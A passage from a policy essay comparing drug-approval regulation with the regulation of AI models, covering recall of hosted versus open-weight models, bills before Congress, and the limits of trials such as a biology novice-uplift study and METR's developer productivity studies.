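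Cato goes a little too far, since Anthropic did publish a description of the bypass and its repair. But a company's explanation is no substitute for a public rule, and Anthropic itself writes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would score each jailbreak by how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Companies with products at stake should not make the final decision on such a scale, though an agency could adopt something like it after public comment. For hosted models, the government's power to withdraw is at least as strong as the FDA's. The missing standard is a fault in how the government used that power, and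 Congress could correct it.

A fast withdrawal also interrupts every legitimate use at once. In this case the damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison saw recommended one of them.

### Copies that stay in circulation

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team based in China published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before publication, but the team said it had "accidentally missed" the testing step, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft deleted the model within hours. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and uploaded their own copies. One copy was still available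 in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where its page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

The surviving copies probably did little damage. The board's tests covered problems such as violent or disturbing content, and the developers rated their best model slightly below a version of GPT-4. But a model that could help someone break into company networks would have spread the same way.

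Drug recalls are imperfect too, because some patients never hear of them and keep the tablets. But those tablets run out or expire, and nobody can make more without a factory. A file of weights does not wear out, and anyone who has one can copy it in minutes. A government could order websites to remove their copies. It could also press cloud companies to stop running the model, which would matter most for large models that need expensive hardware. These steps would reduce casual use but would not stop a capable group that has the file and its own computers, which may be the group the regulator worries about most.

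Licence terms offer little more protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this. They propose tiered release, in which a developer widens access to a model in stages according to its assessed risk, and publishes the weights only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be controlled. They want to preserve openness where it is safe, because open models support research and give more people access to powerful tools. They also observe that no common standard exists, so one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

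### What the ability to recall is worth

An invented example shows how much stricter the standard for open weights might need to be. Suppose a model brings 5 units of benefit a month for 24 months. It has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that does 60 units of harm a month and comes to light after two months.

| | No defect (90% chance) | Defect (10% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can recall the model | 24 × 5 = 120 | 2 × 5 − 2 × 60 = −110 | 108 − 11 = +97 |
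| The developer cannot recall it | 24 × 5 = 120 | 24 × 5 − 24 × 60 = −1,320 | 108 − 132 = −24 |

The model and the evidence are the same in both rows. If the model can be recalled, release is worthwhile as long as the chance of a defect is below about 52%. If it can't be recalled, the chance has to be below about 8%, so the developer needs much more convincing tests.

The second row assumes that the defect does the same damage every month until the end. But defences may improve, for instance because software companies repair the flaws that attackers were using the model to find. If the damage stops early, the expected value is 120 minus 6 for each month it lasted, so open release is worthwhile if defenders solve the problem within 20 months. That is plausible for many software flaws but much less so for help with biological weapons.

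Similar models may also be public already. If attackers could do three quarters of the damage with existing models, the new model adds only 15 units of harm a month, and the expected value without recall rises from −24 to +84. But the benefits have to be measured against the same baseline. If legitimate users could get three quarters of them from existing models, the new model adds only 1.25 units a month, and the expected value falls to −6.

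Open weights may bring benefits that a hosted model cannot, such as letting a hospital run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. In the example, open release breaks even if the benefit is 6 units a month instead of 5, but it needs about 10 units a month to match the hosted version. The hosted version's +97 is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the risk that someone steals the weights. Carpenter and Ezell note that an abandoned drug usually does no harm, whereas thieves could take and use a model that its developer never released.

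A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights later. If it waits two months and publishes only when no defect has appeared, the expected value is again +97, because the defect would appear while recall was still possible. This is a good argument for staged release, though some dangers emerge only when people modify the weights, and a hosted trial would miss those unless testers modified the weights too. Regulators can also learn from other companies' hosted models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, a gap Epoch expected to shrink. While the gap lasts, regulators can see what a given level of capability does in practice before anyone publishes weights at that level.

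### Updates and open weights in the bills before Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This is much closer to approval regulation than the voluntary testing in the June order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with two rivals but does not discuss how it would treat updates or open weights, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on both.

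If approval covered only a model's first release, a company could get a modest version approved and then improve it without further review. But requiring approval for every update would constantly delay providers' changes, including safety fixes. A workable rule would probably combine a change control plan for routine updates with a new review whenever a model crossed a limit on a test for severe hazards.

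Open weights would need a stricter standard than hosted models, because refusing approval has little effect once the weights are published. A single standard would be either too lax for open weights or needlessly strict for hosted models. The SAFE AI Act, one of the rival bills, would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Such an order could stop a provider's service, but it would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

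The same problem affects the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A company that has published its weights can turn off its own servers but not anyone else's. Read strictly, a duty to keep a working switch would prevent developers from publishing the weights of any system the bill covers.

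## Benefits and harms that trials do not capture

A regulator that can withdraw a model still has to find out whether the model does more good than harm. For a cancer drug, researchers can count how many patients in each group are alive after two years, and survival is clearly a benefit. A general-purpose model helps one person finish a spreadsheet and another practise Spanish, and no single outcome measures both. The model may also harm people who never use it, and an ordinary trial would miss those harms.

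### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Cancer researchers often cannot wait for survival data, so they measure tumour growth instead. Diabetes researchers use A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. In some fields, most or all new drugs are now approved on surrogate endpoints like these, according to Carpenter and Ezell. A surrogate can mislead, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

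A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, is also a surrogate. A model's score on law exam questions is quick and cheap to obtain, but clients care whether they get better contracts or pay less for them. To validate the score, researchers would have to give higher-scoring and lower-scoring models to similar groups of lawyers and compare the contracts. They would have to do the same for teaching, programming and every other important use.

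Developers seldom establish a link between test scores and real-world outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues write that real work often has fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure, and that few evaluations involve representative numbers of people. If a model saw the test questions during training, as may happen, its score is weak evidence even of the skill the test is meant to measure.

Even with perfect measurements, a regulator would still have to add up different kinds of benefit and harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that Model A saves office workers 100,000 hours a month, while Model B saves them only 60,000 hours but helps 2,000 more pupils pass mathematics. Which model is better depends on how many hours of office work a pass is worth, and no trial can determine that. At 10 hours per pass, Model B's total benefit is equivalent to 80,000 hours, so Model A is better. At 30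 hours per pass, Model B's total rises to 120,000 hours, which makes it the better model.

Drug reviewers also make value judgements, such as how much nausea an extra month of life justifies. But the same patients experience the benefit and the harm, and the FDA can ask people with the disease what they would accept. The AI Now Institute argues that measures of AI's efficacy should include benefits to society and should not be based mainly on profit or growth. This rules out money, the most convenient common unit for comparing benefits and harms, and AI Now acknowledges that other fields have found non-economic benefits hard to measure.

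### Novices in a laboratory

Trials are more useful when the question is narrow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

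Participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers decided in advance that the main endpoint would be completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. Benchmarks had suggested the models would help, since leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

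So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out an effect from the models. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

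The trial also showed signs of a modest benefit. The group with models did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 68.8% of members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

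The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants used the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended. Developers have since released much stronger models, and users have had more practice. Software that connects a model to laboratory equipment might also help more than a chat window. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so even a participant who completed everything might have failed outside the study.

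A regulator could run trials like the one by Hong and colleagues for a few severe hazards. It would need many more participants, or easier tasks, to get a clear answer. It would also have to repeat the trial as models improved, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps developers work faster. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

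This trial's endpoint makes it more informative than many others. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, but AI can increase both without increasing useful work. Becker and colleagues measured how long developers took to finish tasks defined before randomization. They do not claim that AI slows down programmers in general, since their developers were experts on large, familiar projects and used the tools of early 2025.

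METR, the research group behind the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI appeared to help this time. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

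Most of this reluctance affected the trial before tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The remaining tasks still had a fair control group, but they were no longer typical. Suppose 100 tasks would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an overall saving of 25%. If developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is only about 16%.

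Reluctance to work without AI also weakened the control group. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. METR considers this a smaller problem than the missing developers and tasks. It thinks its estimates probably understate AI's benefit, though it adds that a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

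Drug researchers can often keep patients from dropping out of a control group by giving them a placebo, because the patients do not know whether they are getting the drug. This does not work for software developers in an AI trial, who always know whether they can use AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Researchers could also compare a new model with an older one, but this would measure only the new model's improvement over the older one.

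Surveys are easier to run but much less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR doubts the size of these figures, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

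### Harm that reaches the control group

Trials of this kind assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call no interference. This is reasonable for the blood-pressure tablet, because one patient's tablet does not affect another patient's blood pressure, but it is less reasonable for AI. A job applicant who writes a cover letter with a model may gain an advantage over other applicants. Once most applicants do the same, employers may stop trusting cover letters, including those that people wrote themselves.

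In an invented example, everyone starts with a wellbeing score of 70 and half the population adopts a model. Widespread use lowers everyone's score by 4 points, to 66, but each user also gains 3 points.

| | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 70 | 69 | −1 |
| Non-users | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Users' advantage over non-users | 0 | +3 | |

A trial that compares users of the model with non-users after its release finds a benefit of 3 points, although both groups are worse off than before. Random assignment does not reveal this harm, because it lowers both groups' scores equally. The model's popularity is not evidence of a net benefit either. Each person is 3 points better off using it, whatever everyone else does, so people may keep choosing a product whose release has made them all worse off.

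Running the trial before release gives the same result for a different reason. With only a few hundred users, the shared harm has not yet developed, so users score 73 and everyone else still scores 70.

Researchers can detect a shared harm by randomising whole communities. If they introduce the model in half the towns in a group and half the residents there use it, the average score in those towns falls to 67.5 while the other towns stay at 70. Vaccine researchers use this design because vaccinated people also protect their neighbours. The design could work for local effects of a hosted model, such as those on schools, but not for harms that spread online, because a forged video made in one town can also mislead people in the comparison towns.

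Sometimes the people at risk do not use the product. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, police forces and banks often use AI on people with less power, who may not know it is being used. A trial of a recruitment tool could measure how much time it saves recruiters without measuring what happens to applicants. This omission is easier to correct than a shared harm, because researchers can identify the applicants and include their outcomes in the trial.

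### Vaccines, opioids and tobacco

The FDA sometimes considers people other than the patient, so drug regulation offers some lessons about harm to society. When the agency reviews drugs and vaccines for infectious diseases, it takes account of the risk of transmission. For controlled substances, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among anyone who might get hold of the drug.

Opioid painkillers are the clearest case. A tablet that relieves one person's pain may end up with a relative who becomes addicted. In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA said that it weighs misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others", along with any features of a drug that might reduce these risks. The FDA says a National Academies committee advised it in 2017 to take a "systems approach" to the effects of opioids on public health. The latest version of the guidance, *Opioid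 Analgesic Drugs* (2026), is still a draft.

The agency also required manufacturers to study opioids after approval. Those studies measured misuse, addiction and overdose among patients on long-term treatment, and the FDA ordered labelling changes as a result. The studies covered patients, whom researchers can follow through medical records, but relatives who take a patient's tablets are harder to track.

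Under a 2009 statute, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health across the whole population, including non-users. The agency must consider how likely existing users are to quit and how likely other people are to start, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains. For e-cigarettes, this mostly means weighing adults who give up cigarettes against teenagers who take up vaping.

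Suppose an e-cigarette gets 100 smokers to switch, each of whom gains five years of healthy life, and attracts 150 teenagers, each of whom loses two. The population gains 200 years (500 minus 300). If the product attracts 300 teenagers, the population loses 100 years. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but the gains and losses are both measured in years of healthy life. *What is appropriate for the protection of the public health* (2020), a legal article, finds that only health effects count towards the standard named in its title.

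Even so, the standard is hard to apply consistently. By January 2025 the agency had authorised 34 tobacco- and menthol-flavoured e-cigarettes. It had authorised no sweet-flavoured ones because it had not seen enough evidence that their benefit to adult smokers outweighed their appeal to young people. In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit-flavoured products, made by Glas. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that these were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping smokers quit. The agency accepted them because it thought young people were unlikely to use devices that have to be unlocked.

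The courts have also disagreed about the FDA's refusals. In 2025, the Supreme Court largely upheld the agency's approach to sweet flavours. But in August 2026, an appeals court overturned decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured products because it found that the agency had unlawfully imposed what amounted to a ban (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

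### Deciding which of AI's harms count

In each of these cases, the regulator knows which harms to look for, and all are harms to health. AI's possible harms are more varied. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses from cyberattacks, physical harm from weapons, gradual erosion of trust, and violations of rights such as discrimination. They observe that it may seem impossible to put these on one scale, and that it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some harms also build up over months of conversations, whereas developers mostly test their safeguards on short ones.

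Congress could shorten the list of effects a regulator must weigh, as it did for tobacco. It might, for example, limit the list to deaths, injuries and financial losses from crime. Researchers can at least try to estimate those, and the regulator would not have to decide how many jobs a medical discovery is worth. Similarly, the FDA does not refuse a drug because it would put surgeons out of work. But many people worry about AI because of its effects on jobs, education and public debate. Leaving those effects to other laws would make approval more workable, but an approved model could still do a great deal of harm that the regulator had not considered.

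### Risks without probabilities or large samples

Even with a short list of harms, the regulator would still not know how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have studied liver damage extensively and have good statistical models of it. Trials and later use also involve enough patients for researchers to estimate how often it happens.

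Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. In the first, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, they cannot complete the list, because more capable models may create dangers that nobody has imagined. Researchers also have no large sample from which to learn about catastrophes, because they cannot observe 3,000 separate societies that have each released the same model, as they can observe 3,000 patients in a drug trial.

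Red-teaming helps only partly, since testers tend to look for problems they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But they also caution that being able to imagine a disaster does not justify the strictest possible rule, and that a regulator should consider how people would respond to the danger.

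They conclude that approval regulation is currently a poor fit for frontier AI. They think the most important obstacle may be the lack of large samples, well-defined risks and established indicators of catastrophe. The other main obstacle is enforcement. But they reject the idea that such a regime is impossible, and the FDA's history supports them. In 1906 Congress let the federal government remove drugs from the market but not block new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962.

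AI regulators could learn gradually in the same way, by starting with lighter rules and incident reports, although Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe harm could happen first.

### What regulators can already measure

Cyber capability is an exception to much of this. According to Just Security, it is far less open to dispute than whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the evidence so far supports this. Hong and colleagues' eight-week biology study of 153 people gave an uncertain answer, while the UK AI Security Institute got clear results from tests on simulated networks.

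A regulator could refuse any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But success on a simulated network is a surrogate for real-world damage, which also depends on how many attackers use the model and how quickly companies fix their software. The same skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, so a higher score could mean more benefit as well as more risk. Regulators can use the test to enforce a limit, but people still have to decide where to set it.

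Post-market monitoring is better suited to diffuse harms, which develop gradually and may become visible only after millions of people have used a model. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of information it can use: where organisations use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents or wider effects follow. All three are incomplete because companies disclose usage data selectively, incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and detailed records of conversations raise privacy concerns. A regulator could require better reporting, as the FDA does for drugs.

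More data would not necessarily reveal the cause of a harm. In the wellbeing example, a national survey would show the average falling from 70 to 67.5, but a recession could have the same effect. If several companies had released similar models, the regulator would also have to decide whose approval to reconsider. The cause could be easier to identify if the provider of a hosted model released it in some regions several months before others, so that researchers could compare them. A regulator could make this staged release a condition of approval, much as the FDA required the maker of Tryvio to study pregnancies.
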